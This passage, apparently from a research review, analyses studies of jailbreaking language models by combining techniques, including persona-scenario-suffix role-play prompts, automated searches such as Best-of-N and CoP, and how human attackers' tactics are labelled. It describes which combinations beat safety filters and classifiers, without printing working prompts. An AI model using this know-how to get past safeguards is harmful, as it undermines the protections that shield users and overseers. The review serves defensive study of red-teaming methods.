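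The reverse order has a similar problem. A table shows false claims followed by fictional framing as a gain on all three models, although the team concludes that no pair improves on all three. The most likely explanation is that the table compares each pair only with its first technique. The results section is more reliable because it compares pairs that include fictional framing with the score of each technique alone.

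The choice of models matters more than any of this. Bugnot and colleagues chose older ones because newer guardrails might have blocked the weak techniques completely, leaving nothing to measure. That was sensible for studying interactions, but it makes the 5–14% a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Stronger models are less likely to be confused by two techniques at once, which should make combinations more effective. They may also recognise well-known techniques more reliably, which should make combinations less effective. Results from the study's three models can't show which effect is larger, and the pairs that work differ from model to model.

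### A role-play prompt in three parts

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* avoided the persistence problem by building its prompts from fixed blocks of text. It used four role-play prompts, each with a different professional setting and divided into three parts. The persona gives the model its identity and assignment. The scenario introduces the harmful request as part of a situation. The suffix follows the request and contains the task, the rules and the answer format.

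They then tested all eight combinations of the three parts in a full factorial design, from the plain request to the complete prompt. They used 257 requests from one standard set and 200 from another on four small models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They recorded 58,496 answers, which a language model sorted into refusals, harmful answers that gave concrete help, and everything else.

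For the first three models, the average rates were:

| Parts in the prompt | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Used alone, the three parts produce gains that add up to about 22 percentage points, but the complete prompt gains 66. The strongest pair, the scenario and the suffix, reaches 65.8%. This is higher than all the baselines from the previous section: 26% for the better part alone, 32% for the sum of the two effects, 35% for the sum in log-odds, and 41% for two separate attempts.

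With all four models included, the interaction between scenario and suffix is +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 points with it. The second figure uses the same calculation as the first, but with the persona added to all four conditions. It is the result for the complete prompt, minus the result for persona and scenario together, minus the result for persona and suffix together, plus the result for the persona alone.

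The negative interaction of −9.2 means that the last part adds less than it would have added earlier, because the persona and either of the other parts already produce much of the increase in the success rate. The complete prompt is still the most successful of the eight, and adding the persona to the scenario and suffix raises the rate by 12.4 points.

Most of the −9.2 seems to come from one model, Qwen3. The other three average −3.5, so Qwen3's interaction must be about −26. The complete prompt already succeeded about 92% of the time on Qwen3, and without a negative interaction it would have needed to succeed about 118% of the time, which is impossible. This is the ceiling effect described earlier, so I would not read the minus sign as evidence that the persona makes the other two parts interfere with each other.

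The measured interaction also depends on the choice of outcome. Combining a persona with a scenario reduces refusals to 23.6%, and combining a scenario with a suffix reduces them to 23.7%, but the second pair produces harmful answers 15 percentage points more often. If only refusals had been counted, the first pair would have shown the larger interaction.

The study may also help explain why the scenario and the suffix work well together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced selected internal signals with the ones the model had produced when a part of the prompt was missing. For the scenario, the largest reduction in harmful answers was 56.2 points, from replacing signals in three attention heads (components that move information between words) in one layer. For the suffix, the largest reduction was 33.3 points, from a different kind of component in an earlier layer. Two parts of a prompt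 that act at different places in a model might well add to each other's effect. But this result comes from one small model and one of the four prompts, and further tests didn't establish how the components were connected.

Part of the +35.0 may be an artifact of how the researchers built the prompts. They wrote each prompt as a whole and then took it apart, so some of the incomplete versions don't make much sense. For example, a suffix alone may ask for a report on a situation that nobody has described. Low scores for these fragments would make the complete version look like more than the sum of its parts. Length is another possible cause.

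### Why doubtful labels leave the sign open

The +35.0 has a narrow confidence interval, from 32.9 to 37.0. It accounts for chance in which requests were in the test, but not for labelling errors. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers, about one in six, as uncertain, and had labelled 8,001 of those as harmful.

The researchers worked out how far wrong labels could move the result in the worst case. They first let every answer in the "everything else" category count as either harmful or not, whichever hurt the estimate most. Then they did the same with the uncertain answers as well:

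| Result | Saved labels | "Everything else" may change | Uncertain labels may change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction without persona | +35.0 | +11.4 to +51.8 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| Interaction with persona | −9.2 | −41.8 to +12.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |
| Gain from adding scenario to suffix | +38.4 | +30.3 to +47.7 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
| Gain from adding suffix to scenario | +53.7 | +38.3 to +63.0 | +17.9 to +66.1 |

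The ranges for the interactions are wide because each interaction combines four success rates, and the worst case shifts all four in the direction that lowers it. For an interaction to drop from +35.0 to −10.2, the rates for the plain request and the scenario–suffix combination have to fall while the rates for the scenario alone and the suffix alone rise, by an average of about 11 points per rate.

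Errors that line up so neatly are unlikely. It is more likely that the judge labeled too many answers harmful. If Qwen3 resembles the other models, about a third of its harmful labels are doubtful. If these were spread evenly and all wrong, all four rates would shrink by a third and the interaction would fall to about +23, which is still clearly positive. The interaction would shrink further if the doubtful labels were concentrated among prompts with both scenario and suffix. This is possible because these prompts ask for reports and simulations, and it's often hard to tell whether such an answer gives real help. The researchers gave the judge more detailed instructions on this point for later parts of the study, but the factorial results keep the older labels.

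The results in the last two rows of the table are more certain. Even under the worst-case reading of the doubtful labels, the combination of scenario and suffix beats the suffix alone by 9.9 points and the scenario alone by 17.9, so it is a better attack than either part. The parts probably strengthen each other when the persona is absent, but with the persona they could either strengthen or weaken each other.

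### Arbitrary pairs and designed combinations

The two large studies seem at first to disagree. Most of the pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested worked no better than the stronger technique in the pair. In the other study, every pair of role-play components worked far better than either component alone.

The experiments differed in how they selected combinations. Bugnot and colleagues tried every ordered pair on their list, including many that no attacker would bother with, and used software to join them. The role-play researchers started from prompts that people had written to work as a whole. Wei and colleagues and Shida and colleagues also chose their combinations. Results from chosen combinations show what a combination can do, but not how often combining helps, because researchers don't report the combinations they considered and dropped.

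Only the study of all 132 pairs provides much evidence about the typical combination, which did worse there than its better technique alone. I think that holds for automatically joined pairs on models of that generation, because most pairs failed even though the lack of a significance test made it easier to pass. This result doesn't show that combinations are a minor risk, because an attacker doesn't pick pairs at random and needs only one that works on the target model.

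The role-play results also show why testing techniques one at a time isn't enough. On those three models, plain requests got harmful answers 13.9% of the time. The persona, the scenario and the suffix, tested separately, got them between 17.7% and 26.4% of the time, while the complete prompt got them 80.2% of the time. Someone who ran only the separate tests might reasonably have treated all three techniques as minor problems.

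## What searches over many combinations find

In the experiment by Bugnot and colleagues, the typical pair of techniques did worse than the better of the two techniques used alone. That matters little to an attacker whose software can try hundreds of combinations, because the attacker can use only the best one.

### Winners and false winners

Suppose the best single technique succeeds on 10% of requests, and a program tests 1,000 combinations. Ten succeed on 60% of requests, six times as often as the best single technique, and the other 990 succeed on 10%. The average across all 1,000 is 10.5%, so judging by the average alone, combining techniques seems to add almost nothing.

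The program still has to find those ten. Suppose it tries each combination on five requests and keeps those that succeed on at least three. Each weak combination has a 0.9% chance of passing, so about eight of the 990 pass by luck.

| True success rate | Combinations | Number that pass | Average rate in the search, among those that pass | Rate on fresh requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 8 | 61% | 10% |
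| 60% | 10 | 7 | 72% | 60% |

More than half of the 15 winners are false positives. All 15 together average 66% success in the search but about 33% on new requests. Retesting each one on 50 new requests would separate the weak combinations from the strong almost perfectly, since a weak one would succeed on about five and a strong one on about 30. Reusing the original five requests would be a poor check, because a weak combination may have passed only because those five were easy.

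The best result of a search exceeds the average partly because some combinations are better and partly because some score well by chance. Trying more combinations therefore tends to raise the best score, even if every combination is equally good.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, carried out this kind of retest. For each target model, their program scored 50 candidate prompts on 50 requests. They then tried the winners on 470 other requests from the same collection:

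| Target model | Best prompt, search requests | Best prompt, fresh requests |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| Llama 2 | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 38.0% | 46.8% |

The rate fell by 6 to 11 points on three models. These drops are far smaller than in the invented example, probably because chance affects a rate based on 50 requests less than one based on five. The rise on GPT-4 suggests that the fresh requests were easier for that model, or that the rise was due to chance.

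### Whether longer combinations work better

Wei and colleagues got their best results on GPT-4 by adding techniques to a combination, but they tested only a few hand-picked combinations. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, automated the choice. In each round, a language model generated 20 new attacks based on 15 earlier ones, and the program scored each new attack on five requests. Across 10,460 attacks on six models, the success rate generally rose with the number of components.

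That trend doesn't prove that the extra components caused the extra successes. The program used attacks with above-average scores as examples for later rounds, so the longer attacks may have come from later rounds with better examples. Removing one component at a time from the successful attacks would be a fairer test. The judge was also unreliable. When Doumbouya and colleagues compared its labels with human labels, only 72% of the answers it labeled harmful were harmful.

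The team retested the ten best attacks for each model on 50 requests. The highest success rates were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama 3 70B, 88% on GPT-3.5, 82% on Claude 3 Haiku, 74% on Llama 3 8B and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. These beat the best of 22 existing attacks by 10 to 50 percentage points. Far more effort went into the new attacks, which were selected through a long search against each model, while the existing ones had no such tuning.

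Some attacks on the two Claude models had scored 100% on five requests during the search, and luck could explain much of the fall in their scores in the retest. But by then Anthropic had noticed the experiments and added safety filters to the team's account, so the effects of luck and the filters can't be separated.

Doumbouya and colleagues tracked progress by averaging the 20 best attacks found so far. That average can never fall, and luck raises it even when the search learns nothing. Comparing search methods after the same number of rounds is more useful. On GPT-4o, a method that favoured successful examples beat one that picked examples at random, so the search did learn something.

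*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) tested the number of techniques more directly. Its software drew between one and six techniques at random from a collection taken from real chatbot conversations, and a language model worked them into each request. The target was Vicuna 7B, with 41 requests:

| Techniques drawn | Requests broken | Score for finding different successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 65.4% |
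| 2 | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 87.8% | 77.1% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| 6 | 90.2% | 79.0% |

The middle column shows no benefit from adding techniques. Its values range only from 36 to 39 requests out of 41, and Vicuna was so easy to break that a combination had little room to do better.

The last column measures how often the method found a target number of clearly different successful prompts, averaged over targets of one to five. Every row had the same limit of 30 attempts, and the score rose as techniques were added, up to about four. Adding techniques therefore produced a wider variety of successful prompts for each request, but did not increase the number of requests for which an attack succeeded. That variety is useful to a developer who wants examples for safety training.

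Xiao and colleagues found that adding a technique could make an attack less successful. They combined the best prompts from their search with one of four techniques for rewriting the request, such as misspelling sensitive words. The success rate of the best prompt fell from 70.0% to between 58.7% and 67.3% on Llama 2, and from 66.7% to between 56.7% and 60.7% on GPT-3.5. The number of attempts was the same with and without rewriting. However, the search had selected these prompts for use with unaltered requests, which put every later addition at a disadvantage. A search that included rewriting from the start might have selected different prompts.

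Translating the requests into Zulu lowered the best prompt's success rate on GPT-4 from 38% to 34%, but raised the share of requests on which at least one of the five best prompts succeeded from 44% to 76%. Perhaps the five prompts succeeded on different requests once the language changed. The judge, a trained classifier, may also have overcounted successes. The trained classifier that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored a translation attack far higher than a stricter judge did.

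### Combining a technique with many attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) searched by repetition, sending each request repeatedly with random changes to its spelling and capital letters until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, this drew harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78% of 159 requests.

The researchers then added a second technique, a long series of examples in which a model complies with harmful requests. The examples alone had a success rate of 6.3%. Adding them to the random changes raised the final rate by about 20 percentage points, and the combination reached 74% in 274 attempts, compared with 6,000 for the random changes alone. The paper reports a 28-fold reduction in attempts in one place and a 34-fold reduction for Claude and GPT-4o in another, but 6,000 divided by 274 is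 about 22. With a different second technique, the final rate rose from 86% to 97% on GPT-4o and by 27 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These results compare random changes with and without a second technique at the same number of attempts, not counting the queries used to prepare the second technique. The combination clearly beat random changes alone. However, the results don't include an equally long run of the second technique alone, which might have done much better than 6.3% with thousands of attempts.

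Many of the successful prompts also worked partly by chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again at the same level of randomness, only about 30% of the answers were harmful, ranging from 15% on the Gemini models to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A dataset that stores only the successful prompts would make them look much more reliable than they are.

Unequal budgets caused a larger problem in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They attacked three small models protected by SAGE, a defence that makes a model assess a request before answering it. Each result covers 100 requests:

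| Target model | Encoding, one attempt | Random spelling changes, 100 attempts | Encoding, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 3.0% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8% | 0.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 15% |

The last column shows one technique repeated, because the encoded prompt was identical in all 100 attempts. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a combination of encoding and search, and report that it is 9 to 68 times the sum of its parts. If every request were equally hard and attempts were independent, repetition alone would raise the figures in the first column to 99%, 83% and 20%. The actual results are all lower, so they give no sign that encoding and repetition strengthen each other.

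A matched comparison in the same study is more informative. With 100 attempts and no variation in the prompt, the encoding raised the number of requests for which the attack succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B from 7 to 67. Variation mattered more against a different defence, a classifier that screens requests before they reach the model. With the encoding held constant, variation raised the number from 13 to 57. A combination chosen to beat one defence may therefore contain the wrong techniques for another.

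The study also shows that an average can mislead a defender. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and a screening classifier stopped 95.6%, but after 100 attempts per request, attackers had broken 12 of the 100 requests under SAGE and 10 under the classifier. SAGE's failures were rare but were spread across many different requests. The protected model makes a new safety decision each time, so an attacker who keeps asking gets more chances for it to make a mistake.

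### Programs that choose the combination

Newer systems let a program decide which techniques to combine. In *CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025), short for Composition-of-Principles, a language model picks one or more of seven techniques, checks how well the resulting prompt worked and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. The system succeeded on 71% to 77% of 400 requests against several Llama and Gemma models, 78% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 88.75% against GPT-4 Turbo. In a sample of 50 requests, it succeeded on 60% against OpenAI's o1 and 38% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

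The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 19 times over earlier methods. That figure comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where CoP succeeded on 19 of the 50 requests and the best competing method succeeded on one. On GPT-4 Turbo, the best competing method scored 88.5%, practically the same as CoP.

All the methods had a limit of 20 rounds, but this didn't give them equal numbers of attempts. TAP, one of the methods compared with CoP, averaged 33.57 queries per success on o1, so it must have sent more than one prompt in some rounds. The query counts also leave out failed attacks. The difference in attempts probably doesn't explain CoP's lead over TAP, since TAP seems to have had more, but it makes the claims about efficiency hard to judge.

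Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether combining techniques was necessary. Among the successes they analysed on six models, the most common choice was a single technique, adding text around the request, which accounted for 12%. The most common pair accounted for 9.8%. These shares don't show which choice worked best, because they also depend on how often the program tried each one. For example, a technique behind 12% of successes would have a below-average success rate if it made up 30% of attempts.

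Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, ran a better-controlled test. They compared random choice, as in WildTeaming, with a small neural network that learned from each result. Every method had 10,000 attempts on each target, with the same attacking model and the same judge. One version of the learner explored widely, and the other concentrated on whatever was working:

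| Target model | Random choice | Exploring learner | Concentrating learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Learning clearly raised the success rate, but each attempt paired one technique with one harmful request, and the learner chose both, so it could improve its score by picking requests that the model was more likely to answer. It may have done so, since the requests behind the concentrating learner's successes were more alike than those behind the random successes, while its techniques stayed almost as varied. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the models were guarded against particular kinds of request, not necessarily against particular kinds of technique.

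In a further test, the learner chose only the technique for each of 400 fixed requests. It succeeded on all of them with Mistral 7B and on 93.4% with Llama 3 70B, compared with 97.6% and 67.2% for the best earlier method, whose results came from another paper. But the learner had up to 150 attempts per request, and the test did not include random choice for comparison. If random choice succeeded 8.8% of the time on every request, 150 independent attempts would succeed on practically all of them. Requests vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but this test cannot show how much the learner's choice of technique helped.

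The team also repeated the main experiment with three techniques per attempt. With random choice, the success rate was almost the same as with one technique, at 25.0% on Mistral 7B and 17.7% on Llama 3.3 70B. The concentrating learner's success rate fell from 55.8% to 37.1% on Llama 3.3 70B, although its successes covered 2,725 different requests instead of 1,900. It had far more combinations to learn about in the same 10,000 attempts, which may explain the lower rate. The attacking model may also not have used all the techniques it received. As in WildTeaming, adding techniques increased variety but did not raise the success rate.

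### How useful the winning answers are

If the judge counts vague answers as successes, the search will collect combinations that produce them. Zhang and colleagues regraded their successes and counted a request as broken only if at least one answer gave specific, usable help. The number of broken requests fell from 67 to 24 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 15 to 1 on Gemma 2 9B.

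Stacking techniques might make this worse, since a model has more to decode and more instructions to follow. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* offers indirect evidence, having found larger losses of accuracy under longer jailbreaks. This correlation held both among jailbreaks that used ciphers (a rank correlation of 0.59) and among those that didn't (0.72), so the use of ciphers doesn't fully explain it. But length is only a rough measure of stacking, because one elaborate cipher can take more text than three short techniques.

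The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% of its original value on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on an agentic task. Stacking techniques may therefore worsen the model's answers only a little for someone who wants a single fact, but much more for someone who needs help with a long project.

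These figures have their own selection effect. The researchers asked each test question in ten formats and kept the best-scoring format for each jailbreak. This imitates an attacker who tries several formats, but choosing the best of ten noisy scores can make a jailbreak look slightly less damaging than it is.

The strongest attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, uses an automated search to find text that gets a request past a safety classifier when placed before it. On three Claude models, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifier and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. An elaborate cipher got 52% to 92% of the prompts past and reduced accuracy by about a third. The versions that evaded the classifier most thoroughly did no more damage to the answers than the rest, so defenders can't assume that a search for stronger attacks will end in useless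 answers.

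## How many techniques human attackers combine

Published averages for attacks written by people range from one technique per attack to more than six. Much of that range probably comes from how researchers label the attacks. A search program, by contrast, combines as many techniques as its designer allows.

### Six tactics in one prompt

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) reports the highest average, 6.26 "tactics" per prompt. The researchers started with messages that ordinary users had sent to chatbots and that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged. They kept the 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, and GPT-4 listed the tactics in each, 105,438 in all. In samples of 500 prompts from each of three safety-training datasets, GPT-4 found only 1.77 to 2.07 tactics per prompt. The researchers concluded that public training data contained too few elaborate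 attacks.

The instructions to GPT-4 help explain the high figure. They required it to list "ALL" the strategies in a prompt and to be exhaustive but precise. The worked example in the instructions attaches five tactics to one short request, and two of those tactics come from the same pretence of doing research. GPT-4 could also add new tactics when nothing on its list fitted.

That list was very detailed from the start. After reading about 200 prompts, the researchers had identified 35 tactics, including a polite tone and a constraint on writing style. The list counts putting the request into a conversation, a play script, or either of two data formats as four separate tactics. By this count, someone who politely asks for a story in a certain style has used two tactics without trying to get past any safeguard.

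The researchers merged similar tactics, which reduced the 105,438 to 5,688 clusters, but the 6.26 comes from the unmerged list. If GPT-4 described one tactic in a prompt in two nearly identical ways, it therefore counts as two. The clusters can also mix different techniques. The one for role-play as a rule-breaking character includes threats to the model's existence, which other researchers would class as persuasion.

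The gap between user prompts and training data is better evidence than the 6.26 alone, because GPT-4 labelled both. But a labeller can find more tactics in longer prompts, and the filter may have skewed the sample towards elaborate prompts by removing those that the model refused. GPT-4 also found 3.93 tactics per prompt in attacks from PAP, an automated method based on persuasion. A scheme with a single category for persuasion would give many of those prompts one label.

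*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found a lower average, four strategies per attempt, using a shorter list of 27. It analysed a public competition in which people attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. A Gemini model tagged each submission with up to eight strategies, and the researchers then reduced the results to the list of 27 and assigned these back to the attempts. This is more recent evidence that people combine techniques, but a model did the initial tagging here too, and attacking an agent differs from persuading a chatbot to answer a harmful question.

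### A challenge with labels made by people

Giarrusso and colleagues hand-labelled the attacks from the Italian experiment described earlier. The students, at Sapienza University of Rome, all attacked the same model, Minerva 7B. Their nine tasks included getting it to make biased statements, give harmful advice, invent facts and reveal a hidden word. Of the 1,364 dialogues, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

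The team sorted 50 techniques into seven families, and one dialogue can count in several. Two further categories covered ready-made trigger phrases that software had discovered in earlier research ("automatic attacks") and dialogues with no technique:

| Category | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Data poisoning (false premises, gradual escalation) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
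| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload (distracting or complicated tasks) | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict (competing instructions) | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation (claims of special permission) | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Dialogues with at least one technique succeeded 14.2% of the time, about twice the rate of those without any. The ranking of the technique families is much less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap even for the most successful family, data poisoning (about 13% to 23%), and the least successful, encoding (about 6% to 15%). The true uncertainty is larger, because the 1,364 items are branches of conversations by only 48 people, and branches of the same conversation aren't independent.

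Students also used the families on different mixes of tasks. In the July 2026 version, Giarrusso and colleagues note that one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, had a success rate of 48%. Any family that students used often on that task would look stronger than it is.

A small change in the data reorders the families by success rate. A chart on the project website of Giarrusso and colleagues covers 1,398 conversations and 195 successes, slightly more than the paper. In the chart, persuasion has a success rate of 17.1% and ranks first among the seven families, up from third in the paper.

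An average for a whole family can also mislead. Encoding and obfuscation includes "lexical techniques", which are phrases that tend to trigger unsafe answers. Students used these on their own in 41 dialogues and succeeded in 12. If the family's 13 successes include all 12, its other 98 dialogues produced only one. The automatic category also has 12 successes and concerns trigger phrases, so the two categories may count some of the same dialogues.

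The choice of techniques probably also depended on the model. Only about 10% of the students' dialogues used encoding or obfuscation, whereas 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used ciphers. Those 28 were hand-picked, so the shares aren't strictly comparable. But an attacker has little reason to use a cipher on a small model that can't read it, so combinations with ciphers may be more common against stronger models.

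### Adding up the family labels

The table's rows add up to 2,457 category entries, or 1.80 per dialogue. The paper doesn't give this total or the figures derived from it below. Keeping only one category per dialogue would remove 1,093 of the entries (44%).

The average doesn't show how many dialogues combined families. If no dialogue had more than two, 1,093 dialogues (80%) would have had two. The share that combined families would be lower the more dialogues had three or four.

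The 1.80 figure also understates the number of techniques, because two techniques from the same family count once. Giarrusso and colleagues report that most dialogues had more than one label. One technique, "benign context framing", presents a request as part of something respectable such as research. Students used it alone in 51 dialogues and with other techniques in 240, so more than four in five uses were in combinations. Role-play was the most common technique in combinations, with 331 uses.

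Successful dialogues did not combine more technique families, on average, than failed ones. The successes had 330 category entries, or 1.78 per dialogue, compared with 1.80 for the failures. That is a difference of only about four entries across all the successes. Excluding dialogues with no technique, the averages were 1.81 for successes and 1.88 for failures.

Combining techniques may still have helped, because the students decided when to do it. Suppose they used one family on an easy task and succeeded 40% of the time. Suppose also that on a hard task, one family succeeded 5% of the time and two families 15%, so they mostly used two. Combining would triple the success rate on the hard task, yet dialogues with two families would succeed less often overall than dialogues with one. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare dialogues on the same task or, better still, randomly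 assign how many techniques each student could use.

### Six successes in twenty

Giarrusso and colleagues name "prefix injection" and "objective juxtaposition" as the most effective pair of techniques. Prefix injection includes telling the model how to begin its answer, and objective juxtaposition puts a harmful goal next to a legitimate one. Together they succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues (30%).

Prefix injection succeeded in 31.1% of dialogues overall, slightly more often than when it was combined with objective juxtaposition. With 19 successes, that rate implies about 61 dialogues. Excluding the 20 that also used objective juxtaposition leaves 41, of which 13 succeeded (32%). Combining the two techniques therefore did not improve on prefix injection, the more successful of them.

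With so few dialogues, the data can't show that the pair is worse either. The 95% confidence interval is 12% to 54% for the pair (6 successes in 20 dialogues) and about 20% to 44% for prefix injection alone. One more success would have raised the pair's rate to 35%, above that of prefix injection alone. If the true rates were 40% for the pair and 31% for prefix injection alone, a study would need about 440 dialogues of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

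The pair's 30% may also be too high because the researchers chose the pair after seeing the results. The taxonomy's middle level has 31 techniques, which make 465 possible pairs, and many of these must have appeared in few dialogues or none.

The same problem arises with DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known family of prompts that combine fiction with competing instructions. These prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues (31.8%, confidence interval 14% to 55%). The 2026 version describes DAN as the most effective composite strategy when the task with the 48% success rate is left out. The study has too little data to rank DAN, the best pair and prefix injection.

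### One tactic for a whole conversation

The students were beginners who attacked a small model for two hours. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues used experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three red-teamers had 30 minutes each to get an answer from a version of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of requests, depending on which of four defences the model had.

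The human red-teamers beat the combined results of six automated attacks by 20 to 65 percentage points on the three defences where a comparison was possible. However, the automated attacks were limited to one message per conversation, while the red-teamers could send as many as they liked.

The resulting dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, contains 537 successful conversations with 2,912 prompts. The attackers were skilled, but each conversation has a single tactic label, so the labels don't show how they combined techniques. Li and colleagues say that jailbreaks can combine several tactics, but they had red-teamers submit only the dominant one. One example in the paper combines a harmless opening request, a game and disguised characters, but its only label is "obfuscation".

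Some of the seven tactics describe different aspects of an attack, so more than one could easily apply. For example, an attacker can move a conversation towards a harmful request in harmless-looking steps ("hidden intention streamline") and also ask for the answer in a particular style ("output format"). Nearly 92% of the successful attacks on the 240 requests took more than one turn, so some of those filed under other tactics may also have escalated gradually.

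Allowing several labels per conversation wouldn't recover every combination, because Li and colleagues group fiction, urgency and emotional appeals under one tactic, "request framing". Giarrusso and colleagues put fiction in one family and urgency and emotional appeals in another. A conversation that combined a story with a false emergency would therefore count as one tactic in the first scheme and two families in the second.

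The four averages come from very different kinds of labelling:

| Source | What has the labels | Who chose them | Labels available | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | One prompt | GPT-4 | 35, plus new ones | 6.26 |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | One attempt | Gemini models, with a final check of the list by people | 27 | 4 |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | One dialogue | The researchers | 7 families and 2 other categories | 1.80 |
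| Li and colleagues | One conversation | The attacker | 7, only one allowed | 1 |

The average falls as the list gets shorter, even though a dialogue has more room for techniques than a single prompt. The attackers and targets also differ, so the table can't show how much of the fall comes from the labels. A fair comparison would apply one scheme to all four sets of attacks. Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks is well suited to this because it includes the attackers' messages and their notes on the tactics they considered. However, it leaves out failed attempts, so relabeling it would show how often successful attackers combine techniques but not whether combining them helps.

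### Whether a model can do the labelling

Labelling thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so researchers would like a model to do it. Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 at this on 91 of their successful jailbreaks, leaving out the tasks about hidden words, arbitrary rules and system prompts.

GPT-5 first had to judge whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. The taxonomy helped on 13 dialogues and hurt on 2, which gives a McNemar statistic of 8.1, so the improvement is probably real. But all 91 dialogues were jailbreaks, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%.

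GPT-5 did far worse at naming the techniques. The measure was recall, the share of the human labels that the model also gave:

| Level of detail | Recall without taxonomy | Recall with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Middle level | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Most detailed level | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 missed about three quarters of the families. A miss rate that high would hide most combinations. Suppose 100 dialogues each combine two families, and the model detects each family 26% of the time, independently. It would find both families in about 7 dialogues, only one in another 38, and neither in the remaining 55. Single techniques would then appear more than five times as common as combinations, even though every dialogue contains a combination.

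GPT-5's instructions may account for part of the low recall. Giarrusso and colleagues asked it for techniques that were likely to make the model comply in its next answer, but the human annotators had marked every technique in the dialogue. If GPT-5 left out a technique because it seemed unimportant, that would count as a miss. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-5 named techniques that weren't there, or how often two human annotators agreed. Newer models may do better, but they would have to be tested the same way.

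*WILDTEAMING at Scale*, by contrast, used instructions that favoured listing everything. How common combinations appear can therefore depend on what the language model has to look for. The classifiers that Bugnot and colleagues used were far more accurate, but their task was easier because each looked for a single known technique.

Models also often label prompts differently from people when each prompt gets only one label. For *The Art of the Jailbreak*, two experts checked the majority vote of six language models on 300 prompts, half of which had been difficult for the models. The vote matched one expert on 54.2% of prompts and the other on 64.8%. Where the two experts agreed, it matched them on 71.1% of prompts. The paper calls the models' unanimous labels a reliable stand-in for expert judgment, which seems generous given the 71.1% match. These labels were for types of cyber-attack, so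 the result is only indirect evidence about technique labels.

Labelling errors can carry over into later experiments. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers trained classifiers that could assign several jailbreak types to a prompt, then used the classifiers' labels to study how to detect new types. If such a study holds back every prompt labelled as role-play to stand in for a new attack, any role-play prompt that the classifier missed stays in the training data. The detector is then trained on examples of the supposedly new attack, so its score will be too high.

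A team could correct its counts by measuring the labeller's recall on a sample that people had labelled, but the correction works poorly when recall is low. At a recall of 0.26, each pair the model finds represents about 15 real ones. In the example above, the model could easily have found 3 or 12 dialogues by chance instead of 7, and the corrected estimate would then be about 45 or 180, when the true number is 100.

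## What is lost when each attack gets one technique label

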